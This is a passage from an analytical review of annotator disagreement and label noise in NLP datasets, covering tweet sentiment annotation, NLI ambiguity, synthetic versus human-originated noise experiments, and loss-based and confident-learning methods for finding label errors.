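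Deleting contested tweets makes sense if the disagreement comes from mistakes. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues argue that poor annotators cannot be the problem, because annotators often agree unanimously on other tweets in the same datasets. Such agreement rules out only very careless annotators. If each label in STS-Gold had a one in ten chance of being a slip, the three annotators would still agree on about 73 per cent of the tweets, almost exactly the share they did agree on. Annotators also reach unanimity more easily on tweets without sentiment. Five people who agree that an announcement about a lunch meeting is objective may still differ in how well they detect sarcasm.

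The better argument against discarding contested tweets is that a system that analyses live tweets cannot identify in advance which ones people would dispute. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues trained a simple classifier with a fourth category for the 615 tweets that had no majority label or a "complicated" majority. It found only 14 per cent of them, and four in five of the tweets it put in that category belonged elsewhere. The classifier that Räbiger and colleagues trained to predict disagreement did little better than chance. Modern language models may do better, but a benchmark without contested tweets would still omit texts that a system will have to classify in use.

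### What a classifier's mistakes can show

Deleting these tweets also makes models look better. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues trained a classifier on positive, negative and objective tweets and tested it separately at each level of agreement. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are right with the share of that label's tweets that the classifier finds. Averaged over the three labels, it was 0.80 on unanimous tweets, 0.68 where four annotators agreed and 0.53 where three did. They concluded that disagreement "cannot simply be attributed to human error", because the contested tweets differ in kind from the others.

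Slips would also lower the scores, because they make the gold labels less reliable. Suppose two labels are equally common and annotators choose the right one 80 per cent of the time. The majority is then right in 80 per cent of three-to-two votes, 98 per cent of four-to-one votes and nearly all unanimous votes. A perfect classifier would appear to get a fifth of the three-to-two tweets wrong, but it would lose only about 2 percentage points on the four-to-one tweets. The real classifier lost 12 points on the four-to-one tweets, much more than slips at this rate can easily explain.

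Kenyon-Dean and colleagues are therefore probably right that the tweets themselves differ, but the contested ones could be difficult rather than ambiguous. A simple classifier and a hasty reader may both miss sarcasm that is clear to an attentive reader. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues also point out that the classifier did about as well when they trained it on all the tweets as when they trained it on tweets with one level of agreement. This is only weak evidence that contested tweets are different in kind. If they followed different rules, training on them alone should have helped, but it lowered the score on them from 0.53 to 0.49. The smaller training set may have cancelled out any benefit.

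### Agreeing with oneself

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, analysed over 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages. Annotators labelled each tweet negative, neutral or positive according to the writer's emotional attitude. Some tweets received two labels, either from the same annotator or from two different ones. The table shows how often the two labels matched in seven languages. The last column, calculated from the same figures, shows how many of the disagreements between annotators involved a neutral label.

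| Language | Same annotator twice | Two annotators | Disagreements involving neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78% | 68% | 90% |
| Polish | 81% | 61% | 84% |
| Slovenian | 71% | 60% | 94% |
| Bulgarian | 79% | 51% | 88% |
| German | 81% | 50% | 95% |
| Spanish | 58% | 45% | 69% |
| Albanian | 58% | 40% | 80% |

In the first five languages, annotators were fairly consistent with themselves but much less so with one another, so they probably had different standards. German shows this most clearly. Two people labelled over 90 per cent of the German tweets, and their alphas for self-agreement were 0.59 and 0.76, but the alpha between German annotators was only 0.34. Since nearly all the German disagreements involved neutral, some annotators may have needed stronger signs of feeling than others to choose positive or negative.

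The figures in the last column are high partly because neutral is so common. If two people labelled the English tweets at random, in the proportions found in that dataset, 77 per cent of their disagreements would involve neutral. But the actual figure is 90 per cent, so people confuse positive with negative less often than they would by chance.

An annotator's self-agreement limits how accurately a model can predict their labels. Suppose an English annotator gives the same label twice 78 per cent of the time. If the inconsistency is spread evenly over the tweets, the annotator chooses their usual label about 88 per cent of the time, so a model that always predicts that label is right about 88 per cent of the time. If the inconsistency comes entirely from tweets on which the annotator picks at random, the best possible model is right only 78 per cent of the time. The limit is therefore between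 78 and 88 per cent. It will be lower if annotators remembered some of their first answers.

When the test labels come from several people, the agreement between annotators matters more. Mozetič and colleagues propose it as an approximate upper bound on a model's performance. For Polish, their classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 tweets, with an alpha of 0.54 against the labels, close to the 0.57 between annotators. But the bound is not strict, and in Bulgarian the classifier scored 0.38 and the annotators 0.37. A model can exceed the bound by predicting each tweet's most popular label, which matches a randomly chosen annotator more often than another annotator's label does.

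Annotators may also contradict their own earlier judgments on the same texts they disagree about with each other. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, annotators changed their scores most on the texts they had originally disagreed about most. Some of this pattern is expected, because an unusually high or low first score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The Spanish and Albanian figures are more likely to reflect poor work than ambiguity. One person labelled over 95 per cent of the Spanish tweets, and their alpha on the 40,116 tweets they labelled twice was only 0.24. Spanish tweets are unlikely to be so much more ambiguous than Polish or Bulgarian ones. Mozetič and colleagues call the work on over 250,000 Spanish tweets largely a waste of effort.

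Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian provide a better comparison, because the languages are so similar that they are hard to tell apart in a tweet. One annotator labelled all the Croatian and Bosnian tweets, with self-agreement alphas of 0.78 and 0.72. Eleven people labelled the Serbian tweets, and their self-agreement was only 0.21, though this is based on 182 repeated tweets. Differences between the texts can hardly explain so large a gap, so it probably comes from the annotators. If annotators often fail to repeat their own labels, some of those labels do not record a stable, legitimate reading of the tweet.

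### A project in which agreement fell

Label quality can also change during a project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled seven batches of 500. Their overall kappa was 0.76, but the kappa for each batch fell from 0.92 in the first to 0.60 in the last, with the sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth.

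Abdulmumin and colleagues mainly blame the way the students worked. As one sign of "autopilot", they report that the students' runs of identical labels grew longer during the project, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the practice batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. But labels drawn at random in the dataset's overall proportions would produce runs averaging about 1.6. In a batch with 55 per cent neutral, 35 per cent negative and 10 per cent positive labels, the average would be about 1.8 even if everyone paid full attention.

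Speed does not explain the decline either. The students got faster, but mostly between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. They also spent about the same time on a tweet whether or not they agreed on it.

The strongest pattern involves how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
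| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

This does not show that the delay itself reduced agreement, because the delays were also longest in the later batches. The average delay was less than a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that the fifth and seventh batches coincided with university deadlines, which could have delayed the students and distracted them. Each batch also contained different tweets. Comparing tweets with short and long delays within the same batch would help separate these explanations, but the table pools all the batches.

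The kappa of 0.98 is surprisingly high. Pairs of students agreed about 98 per cent of the time, whereas annotators in the earlier table repeated even their own labels at most 81 per cent of the time in any language. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time had similar energy levels and similar views of borderline cases. But agreement had already fallen to 0.80 when the gap was between a minute and an hour, and it was no lower at gaps of up to a day. Gradual tiredness or drifting standards would not produce such a sudden drop.

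The students may also have talked to each other. The software hid their labels from one another, but they reached the same tweet within the same minute hundreds of times, so they may well have been working side by side. If they conferred, the three labels on a tweet record one joint decision. The live sessions the paper recommends, in which everyone labels the same tweets together, could then raise agreement without improving the labels.

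Abdulmumin and colleagues also argue that the tweets were not the problem, because agreement hardly depended on their length (kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest) or on how confidently software identified them as Setswana. But neither property measures how ambiguous a tweet's sentiment is. The McGill tweet about missing family food is ten words of plain English, and the annotators still disagreed about it.

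The types of disagreement suggest that ambiguity played a part. Pairs of students split between negative and neutral 1,448 times. The next most common split, between positive and neutral, occurred 420 times. Negative and neutral were also the most common labels, which accounts for much of the difference. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the confusion to indirect and ironic political comment, in which a statement of fact can also be a criticism. Under their guidelines, a tweet that states a fact about a bad event is neutral, and one that explicitly evaluates something is negative. Some students may have misapplied this rule, but it doesn't settle how to label irony, which evaluates without being explicit.

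The paper gives conflicting accounts of how this confusion between negative and neutral changed. One is that it grew in the later batches, and the other is that it was stable while confusion increased across all the labels. Growth across all the labels would suggest inattention, whereas growth mainly between negative and neutral could mean that the students' standards had diverged. Agreement does not always fall over a long project. In *FinnSentiment* (2020), which covers Finnish social media comments, it was higher in the later part.

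### Do detailed instructions help?

If annotators disagree because they have different standards, detailed instructions should bring them closer together. Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues tested this in *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* (2025) with two groups of 53 crowd workers, who labelled the same 252 sentences as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. Other crowd workers had written the sentences to be hard to label, using devices such as sarcasm, rhetorical questions and conflicting opinions. The sentences were not tweets, so the levels of agreement don't carry over directly.

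One group of annotators got a short description of the task with two examples. The other got a definition of sentiment, examples of every label and rules for nine kinds of difficult sentence. Unexpectedly, the group with detailed instructions agreed less, with an alpha of 0.50 compared with 0.59. A week later, its members repeated 77 per cent of their own labels and the other group repeated 80 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant.

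The detailed instructions may have replaced an easy decision with a harder one. The short instructions gave "I liked the food, but the waiter was rude" as an example of mixed sentiment, so workers could label any similar sentence mixed. Under the detailed instructions, workers had to decide which feeling was stronger and choose mixed only if the two were equal. One worker wondered whether "bored" outweighs "like". On sentences with two targets, such as the food and the waiter, agreement (alpha) was over 0.60 with the short instructions and just under 0.40 with the detailed ones.

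Some workers also ignored the rules. The detailed instructions treated a sentence about one team beating another as positive, but one worker labelled such sentences neutral because they were "factual statements not opinions". This was an error under the instructions, though a reasonable view of the sentences.

Detailed instructions produced lower agreement than short ones but more accurate labels by the researchers' own standard. The majority label matched the intended one on 86 per cent of the sentences with detailed instructions and on 79 per cent with short ones. This mostly shows that the rules in the detailed instructions had some effect, because the intended labels followed the same rules. But Äyräväinen and colleagues would have chosen the less accurate labels if they had relied on agreement alone.

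### How the mix differs from inference

In NLI, annotators often disagree about what a sentence means or whether a conclusion is likely enough. With tweets, they can agree on the meaning and still disagree about whether the tweet is too negative to count as neutral. Most disagreements in *Mawqif-XT* also involve the neutral label, and its annotators' agreement on sentiment was only 0.485. Ambiguity is therefore more often a matter of degree in tweets than in NLI, although mixed feelings and sarcasm also produce real differences in interpretation.

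The writer of a tweet usually knows how they felt. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding* that an NLI label normally represents a widely accepted interpretation, not one person's attitude. For film and product reviews, the writer's own rating can supply the sentiment label. A tweet has no rating, so annotators have to infer the writer's feelings from a few words, and they may all be wrong.

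Xiao and colleagues took 120 tweets from a SemEval sentiment dataset and found two more tweets by each writer, on the same topic where possible. Three of the researchers then relabelled the writer's sentiment using all three tweets, and judged 28 of the original labels (23.3 per cent) to be wrong. One writer tweeted that Amazon had promised sale prices to rival Black Friday's. The original label was negative, but the writer's other tweets were enthusiastic about the sale, so the researchers changed the label to positive.

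Many of these labels may be reasonable readings of the tweet even if they misjudge how the writer felt. The language model GPT-4o matched the new labels on 89 per cent of the tweets when it saw all three texts, but on only 74 per cent when it saw just the original. This suggests that some of the new labels depend on information the first annotators did not have. The method also assumes that a person's feelings about a topic stay the same, often over many months. If the task is to label what the tweet expresses, the original annotators' error rate may be lower than 23.3 per cent.

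These studies do not measure how many tweet labels are errors in the narrower sense of a slip or a misreading, because the tweet annotators, unlike VariErr's, did not review their own reasons. The clearest errors in the tweet data, found in the Spanish and Serbian labels, appear to come from particular annotators whose work was unreliable throughout, whereas VariErr's withdrawn answers were spread widely across the items. When looking for errors in tweet labels, it therefore makes sense to check the annotators before the individual tweets.

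## Does artificially added noise behave like human disagreement?

Artificial noise mostly behaves differently from human disagreement and usually does less harm. Researchers studying how bad labels affect a model seldom know which labels are bad, so many treat a dataset's gold labels as correct and have a program change some of them. Models cope well with this noise because the changes are unrelated to the text. When people disagree with the gold label, their labels follow patterns in the text that a model can learn. Whether learning these patterns makes the model worse depends on whether the people are wrong, and most of the experiments simply assume they are.

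### Three ways to change a label

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, set out the usual definitions. A transition matrix T gives the probability that an item x whose correct label is i ends up with the label j:

Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(stored label is j | correct label is i, item x)

Under uniform noise, the program changes every label with the same probability ε and picks each of the other labels equally often. For NLI with ε = 0.2, the matrix is:

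| Correct label | Stored as entailment | Stored as neutral | Stored as contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Contradiction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Class-dependent noise also uses the same matrix for every item, but some label changes can be more common than others. A program might turn a fifth of the neutral labels into entailment and leave the contradiction labels unchanged. Under item-dependent noise, the matrix varies from item to item. A hypothesis that repeats most of the premise's words could then be more likely than others to get a false entailment label.

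### Why uniform noise washes out

Suppose a training set contains many clear entailments like the one about men playing soccer. After 20 per cent uniform noise is added, about 80 per cent of them are still labelled entailment, 10 per cent neutral and 10 per cent contradiction. A model that learns these proportions becomes less confident, but it still ranks entailment first.

The same holds for any number of labels K, up to a limit. Let pⱼ be the share of similar items whose correct label is j. After the noise, the share with the stored label j is

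qⱼ = (1 − ε)pⱼ + ε(1 − pⱼ)/(K − 1)

The first term counts the items that keep the label j, and the second counts those that the program changes to j. Rearranged, this is

qⱼ = ε/(K − 1) + [1 − εK/(K − 1)]pⱼ

The first part is the same for every label. The bracket is positive whenever ε is below (K − 1)/K, which is two-thirds with three labels and one half with two. Below that rate, a label with a larger p also has a larger q, so uniform noise shrinks the differences between labels without changing their order.

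*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) cites an extreme case in which neural networks performed well even with 100 random labels for every original one. If there are ten classes, 100 random labels add about ten to each, so the correct class has about 11 labels and every other class has about ten. A model can learn this small difference from a large enough dataset. With less data it may not, and if it trains for too long it can memorise the random labels one by one.

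Class-dependent noise is less predictable. Suppose that 55 per cent of a group of similar items are labelled neutral and 45 per cent entailment. If a program changes a fifth of the neutral labels to entailment, the split becomes 44 per cent neutral and 56 per cent entailment, so entailment becomes the majority label.

Item-dependent noise can do damage at a much lower overall rate. Suppose one tweet in ten is sarcastic, and annotators wrongly label 60 per cent of the sarcastic tweets positive but make no other mistakes. Only 6 per cent of all labels are wrong, but a model that learns to recognise sarcasm will learn to label it positive, because most of the sarcastic tweets are labelled that way. More data from the same annotators will only make the model more confident in this error.

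### An ambiguous item has no label to flip from

The transition matrix needs a correct label to start from. Of the 100 annotators who judged whether Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. If entailment is correct, 37 per cent of these labels are noise. If neutral is correct, 65 per cent are, and if both are defensible, only 2 per cent are. The item therefore has no noise rate until somebody decides which labels are right.

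Starting from a label distribution instead of a single label doesn't help, because the same votes could come from divided opinion without noise or from one correct label with noise.

### Noise made from annotators' own labels

Chong and colleagues wanted noise that was realistic but easy to control. They also changed gold labels at a chosen rate, but took each new label from those people had given to that item. They called this human-originated noise and built it in three ways.

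The dissenting-label method replaces randomly chosen gold labels with labels from annotators who disagreed, which imitates imperfect quality control. The dissenting-worker method replaces gold labels with all of one annotator's differing labels, then does the same with other annotators until it reaches the target noise rate. This imitates gaps in annotator training. The crowd-majority method requires a second, more trusted set of labels, such as experts' labels. It uses the crowd's majority label wherever that differs from the trusted one, which imitates mistakes that most of a crowd share.

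Chong and colleagues tested the effects on TweetNLP, a set of 1,827 American tweets in which 17 experts had tagged each word's part of speech. Crowd workers later tagged the same tweets. The researchers changed between 0 and 20 per cent of the tags, at eight levels, and trained the language model DeBERTa on each version. They scored each model against equally noisy test tags, which gives the accuracy a researcher would measure in practice, and against the experts' tags, which gives what they call its true accuracy.

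True accuracy stayed high under uniform and class-dependent noise, even at high noise levels. Measured accuracy understates true accuracy because a model's correct answer is marked wrong wherever the program has changed the test tag. If a program changes a fifth of the test tags at random, a model that tags 92 per cent of words correctly scores about 74 per cent.

Under the harder kinds of human-originated noise, true accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, while measured accuracy appeared to rise. The models were learning the crowd's labelling habits, and the test labels reflected the same habits, so predictions that followed them were counted as correct. One comparison used two versions of TweetNLP. The first had 5 per cent noise, mostly from dissenting workers. The second used the crowd's majority tags throughout, and about 20 per cent of these differ from the experts' tags. Models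 trained on the two versions both had a measured accuracy of 89.3 per cent, but their true accuracies were 92.8 and 82.0 per cent respectively.

Human-originated noise also produced lower losses than artificial noise. A model's loss on an item is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the stored label, so an unexpected label produces a high loss. Chong and colleagues compared the losses on changed and unchanged labels using Wasserstein distance, the average distance one set of losses would have to move to match the other. They did the same for IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, where crowd workers had confirmed some real errors.

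| Changed labels | Distance on TweetNLP | Distance on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Class-dependent noise | 5.23 | 4.91 |
| Dissenting label | 4.02 | – |
| Dissenting worker | 3.44 | – |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 | – |
| Confirmed real errors | – | 2.67 |

Real errors therefore look more like the crowd's majority tags than like random changes, although the comparison spans two different tasks. The figure of 2.67 is probably too high, because workers checked only labels that a model had flagged, which leaves out real errors that the models missed.

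### Are the changed labels errors?

Chong and colleagues count every changed label as an error, which assumes that none of the new labels is a valid reading of an ambiguous example. This assumption matters most for SNLI, where the gold label is only the majority of five votes. In their noisy version of SNLI, four-fifths of the changes replace the majority's label with the minority's on pairs where the annotators split three to two.

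This rule applies to items like the parachute pair. Later annotators split evenly between its two labels, so the swap would not turn a right label into a wrong one. For the woman on the bench with headphones, nearly all the later annotators agreed with the original minority, so the swap would improve the benchmark but still count as an added error in the experiment.

Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, applied the same methods and published some of the changed labels. In one example, the premise describes many children sitting in a classroom watching a woman in the front, and the hypothesis is "The woman is teaching the children". The gold label is neutral and the "noisy" label is entailment. The two labels differ on whether a likely conclusion counts as entailment, the most common cause of disagreement that Jiang and de Marneffe identified.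 Agro and Aldarmaki acknowledge that such noise may reflect real ambiguity, and that their supposedly clean test labels may be ambiguous too.

The experts' tags in TweetNLP are a firmer standard, but some of them are also debatable. In a tweet about "Chicagoan early voters", the experts tagged one word as a noun and the crowd tagged it as an adjective, a choice similar to the one for "social" in "social media". The linguists Plank and colleagues consulted did not regard most conflicting tags as errors, so some of the fall in "true" accuracy may have occurred only because the model followed the crowd's conventions rather than the experts'.

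Whether or not the crowd's tags are errors, they differ from the experts' tags in ways that a model can learn, even if it is robust to random changes in the tags. We cannot tell from the experiment how much worse the model has become at tagging.

Agro and Aldarmaki's own results differ sharply between the two datasets. They trained BERT on noisy labels and scored it against the original ones:

| Labels changed | TweetNLP | SNLI |
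|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| 30% | 73.0% | 82.0% |

On TweetNLP, changing 10 per cent of the tags lowered BERT's score by about 9 points, nearly as much as if BERT had repeated every kind of changed tag on new text. Agro and Aldarmaki cite a 2022 test by Dawei Zhu and colleagues in which BERT had withstood random changes. They also tried several remedies, such as combining several models' predictions or removing items with a high loss, but none gave more than small gains on either dataset.

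Agro and Aldarmaki suggest that the noise did little harm on SNLI because its labels were ambiguous to begin with. If two labels are both defensible, replacing one with the other teaches the model little that is false. But the noise rate may also have been lower than stated. Only about a tenth of SNLI has more than one label per pair, and roughly 24,000 pairs have any dissenting label. Agro and Aldarmaki report a training set of 363,043 pairs, so there were too few dissenting labels to replace even 10 per cent of the training labels. They do not explain how they reached the higher rates.

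### One label each, or three?

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested whether it is better to collect several labels per item when single labels are noisy, using a fixed budget of 12,000 labels. In one version, they trained a model on 10,000 items with one label each, then collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 items with the highest loss. The table gives scores, averaged over three models, on MNLI and on DynaSent, a dataset of sentences labelled positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

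| Training labels | MNLI | DynaSent |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| 4,000 items, majority of three labels | 56.9 | 59.8 |
| 10,000 items, with 1,000 relabelled | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| 12,000 items with gold labels (over budget) | 59.6 | 62.0 |

Labelling new items beat adding labels to the same ones on all four tasks and with all three models. Targeted relabelling had the highest average of the three affordable options on every task, but it led labelling new items by at most 0.7 points. That lead is uncertain because scores varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 on MNLI and 1.5 on DynaSent. If relabelling helps, the choice of items probably matters, because relabelling 1,000 random DynaSent items gave a lower score with the one model tested (55.8, against 57.4).

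Single labels also did surprisingly little harm. Replacing them with gold labels on the same number of items raised the scores by less than a point on both datasets. This follows from how Chen and colleagues simulated a single label, which was to draw one annotator's label at random. When the gold label is the majority vote of the same annotators, it is also the label most likely to be drawn. This noise comes from human annotators, but it leaves the most probable label unchanged, just as uniform noise does.

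Chen and colleagues also tried synthetic noise on DynaSent, changing 20 per cent of the gold labels according to an invented class-dependent matrix. Eight methods of handling noise then scored slightly closer together than they had with annotators' labels. The researchers take this as a sign that some methods suit synthetic noise better than real noise. But the standard deviation between methods fell only from 0.34 to 0.28, which is negligible compared with the variation between runs. If anything, the synthetic noise did more harm. One of the models scored 1.3 points lower with it than with gold labels, but only 0.1 points lower with annotators' single labels.

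### When sellers misfile products

Human noise did far more damage than synthetic noise in a test where the mistakes were more clear-cut. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) collected 502,310 product titles from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace with thousands of categories. Sellers had put 15 per cent of these products in the wrong category, and the company's experts had identified the right one. The researchers trained the same model on the correct categories, on the sellers' categories, and on correct categories with 15 per cent synthetic noise. They also tried nine methods for making training robust to noise.

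| Training labels | Standard training | Best of nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| Correct categories | 74.9% | – |
| Uniform noise | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| Class-dependent noise, based on the model's own confusions | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| Sellers' categories | 63.7% | 63.7% |

Several methods recovered part of the accuracy lost to synthetic noise. None measurably recovered the accuracy lost to sellers' mistakes, and three clearly lowered accuracy further.

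Sellers often file all-season tyres under summer tyres, and safety shoes under ankle boots. In many specialised categories, more than half the products were in the wrong place, although the overall rate was 15 per cent. A model trained on such data learns to repeat the mistake. When Rączkowska and colleagues tested models on misfiled products that were not in the training data, the models predicted the seller's wrong category up to 70 per cent of the time. Models trained with uniform noise almost never repeated the wrong label. Repeating 70 per cent of the mistakes would produce wrong answers on about 10.5 per cent of all products, close to the 11 points of accuracy lost.

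Rączkowska and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to mistakes depending on the individual product. But their synthetic noise was spread fairly evenly over the categories, so uneven error rates might account for much of the difference. Wei and colleagues controlled for this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by giving the synthetic noise the same average transition matrix as crowd workers' labels. Standard training still scored 4 to 9 points lower with the workers' labels than with the synthetic ones.

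### A benchmark that seems to disagree

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *NoisywikiHow*, that a model "generalizes much better" under real-world noise than under synthetic noise of the same rate. Their dataset contains 89,143 instructions from the how-to website wikiHow in 158 categories. For example, a model should assign "Check calories on food packaging" to the category "Losing Weight".

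But a program also produced their "real-world" noise. The program keeps a label and replaces its text with a similar one from another category. For example, "Rinse off the paste using warm water" comes from the category on lightening skin but ends up under "Coloring Hair". Although a person could plausibly make this mistake, no one did, and Rączkowska and colleagues classify the noise as synthetic.

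The claim about generalisation rests on how accuracy changed over 20 passes through the training data. At high noise rates, it held steadier with the swapped texts than with uniform noise. The accuracies in the main results don't show the same advantage:

| Items changed | Similar texts swapped in | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.3% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| 40% | 54.6% | 55.7% |
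| 60% | 49.8% | 51.5% |

Both results can be true. Under uniform noise, a model tends to learn the general pattern first, then lose accuracy as it memorises arbitrary labels. Stopping early avoids most of that loss. A swapped text nearly fits its label, so memorising it does less damage. The replacement texts also came from material left over after Wu and colleagues chose the 158 categories, so the model was largely learning to misfile kinds of text that the test did not contain. Sellers' mistakes do more damage because the all-season tyres they misfile also appear in the test.

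NoisywikiHow supports the other studies on another point. Losses on swapped texts overlapped with those on ordinary texts, whereas losses on texts with uniform noise were distinct. Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss items for each other, raised accuracy by more than a percentage point under 40 per cent uniform noise but did not help when 40 per cent of the texts were swapped.

### What each study counts as noise

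Much of the apparent conflict comes from studies defining "noise" and "correct" differently. The last column shows how many points of accuracy a model lost compared with training on the labels the study treated as correct.

| Study | Counted as noise | Counted as correct | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, DynaSent | One annotator's label, drawn at random | Majority of the same annotators | 0.7 |
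| Agro and Aldarmaki, SNLI at 20% | Dissenting annotators' labels | Majority of the same annotators | 1.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, at 20% | Similar texts swapped in by a program | The website's categories | 2.8 |
| Rączkowska and colleagues, at 15% | Sellers' categories | Company experts' categories | 11.1 |
| Agro and Aldarmaki, TweetNLP at 20% | Crowd workers' tags | Experts' tags | 16.6 |

The losses are small where the same annotators supply both the noise and the gold labels, and large where one group supplies the noise and another decides what is correct. The five results also differ in task, model and noise rate, so they don't prove that this is the cause. But the derivation for uniform noise suggests the same explanation. The most common label changes when most of a group shares a labeling habit, but not when votes are scattered around a panel's majority.

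Dissenting votes therefore cannot show what happens when the majority is wrong. In the MNLI item with the added words "said the report", 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment. If a strict semanticist is right that the label should be neutral, the mistake is already the gold label, and noise drawn from those votes would almost never include it.

### Tests on large language models

Recent experiments with large language models mostly use random changes or clear errors, not disagreement. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) randomly flipped labels in a dataset of positive and negative reviews. The accuracy of Qwen2, a model with half a billion parameters, fell from 94.4 per cent with clean labels to 90.7, 81.6 and 57.7 per cent when 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the labels were flipped. The larger Llama-2 scored 94.1 per cent with clean labels and 91.6, 95.1 and 85.1 per cent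 at the same three levels of flipping.

With two labels, the limit for uniform noise is 50 per cent, so the correct label was still the more common one in every test. Qwen2 still fell almost to chance, which shows that staying below the limit can fail to protect a model in practice, when data are limited or the model memorises individual labels. Llama-2 did better with 30 per cent of labels flipped than with none, probably because of variation between runs. Both models are old and small by the standards of late 2026.

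Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a different kind of training, in which a model is rewarded when its final answer to a problem matches the stored one. Earlier research had found that a model learned mathematics almost as well from stored answers that were supposedly all wrong as from correct ones. When Zhu and Kang checked those supposedly wrong answers, at least 16 per cent were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the dataset recorded only one, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised the same answer in a different format.

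Like the SNLI experiments, the earlier research assumed that any answer different from the stored one was an error. This made noise look harmless, because some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. When Zhu and Kang removed those, they found that training on wrong answers gave 8 to 10 per cent lower accuracy than training on right ones.

Zhu and Kang also tested human mistakes by correcting 372 of 600 items from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. Five models trained on the original items scored 5 to 12 per cent lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Human errors therefore matter for large models too, but finding out whether they do more harm than random errors would require adding synthetic noise at the same rate to the same questions.

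Language models increasingly supply the labels, and their mistakes may not be random either. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that these models can introduce systematic biases. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trained smaller models on labels that language models had produced for four datasets. The errors followed no single pattern, and the paper's corrections worked best when they matched the mistakes of the model that had produced the labels.

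## Can errors be found automatically without discarding legitimate readings?

The evidence so far suggests that automatic detectors can't reliably separate errors from legitimate readings. They are good at choosing which labels people should check first, but they also flag many legitimate readings. Most of them look for labels to which a model assigns low probability, and a label can get a low probability because it is wrong or because few people read the text that way.

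### Ranking labels by loss

The simplest detector uses a model's loss on the stored label (−log p, where p is the probability the model gives that label). Chong and colleagues fine-tune a language model on a dataset's training items and apply it to items it has not seen. People then check the labels of those items, starting with the highest loss. The items must be new to the model because it can memorise a wrong label during training and then give it a high probability. A second version averages the probabilities from three models before calculating the loss, which reduces the effect of each model's quirks.

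This method can rank a legitimate minority label as high as a mistake. In the VariErr item about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator chose entailment, apparently by mistake. In the MNLI item that pairs "What changed?" with "Nothing changed", 20 of 100 annotators chose contradiction, a defensible minority reading. If a model gives each of these labels a probability of 5 per cent, both have a loss of 3.0 and rank equally high on the list.

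A better model would solve only part of the problem. If it predicted people's votes perfectly, it would give contradiction a probability of 20 per cent in the second item. The loss for contradiction would fall to 1.6, but this would still be well above the 0.3 for neutral, which got 76 votes. In the "said the report" item, entailment got 97 votes and would have a loss of 0.03. If that label is wrong, the error would be near the bottom of a list ranked by loss.

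### Confident learning

Confident learning also starts from a model's predictions on unseen items, but it estimates how many labels are wrong before flagging any. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied it to ten image, text and audio benchmarks.

The method first estimates how often each stored label goes with each true label. Roughly, an item stored as entailment counts as truly neutral if the model's probability for neutral is at least as high as its average on items stored as neutral. For 1,000 NLI items, the result might look like this:

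| Stored label | Truly entailment | Truly neutral | Truly contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| Neutral | 2% | 31% | 1% |
| Contradiction | 0% | 1% | 32% |

The diagonal adds up to 93 per cent, so the method estimates that 70 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. For each item, it subtracts the highest probability of any other label from the probability of the stored label, then flags the 70 items with the lowest scores. If the stored label for the Jesuit item is entailment, and a model gives 5 per cent to entailment and 90 per cent to contradiction, the item scores −0.85.

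Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends on an item's true class, not on its text. Northcutt and colleagues defend this by noting that people are more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player. But the method also assumes that every item has exactly one true label. In NLI, its counts of confusion between entailment and neutral would therefore include items like Sir James's nod, for which both labels are defensible.

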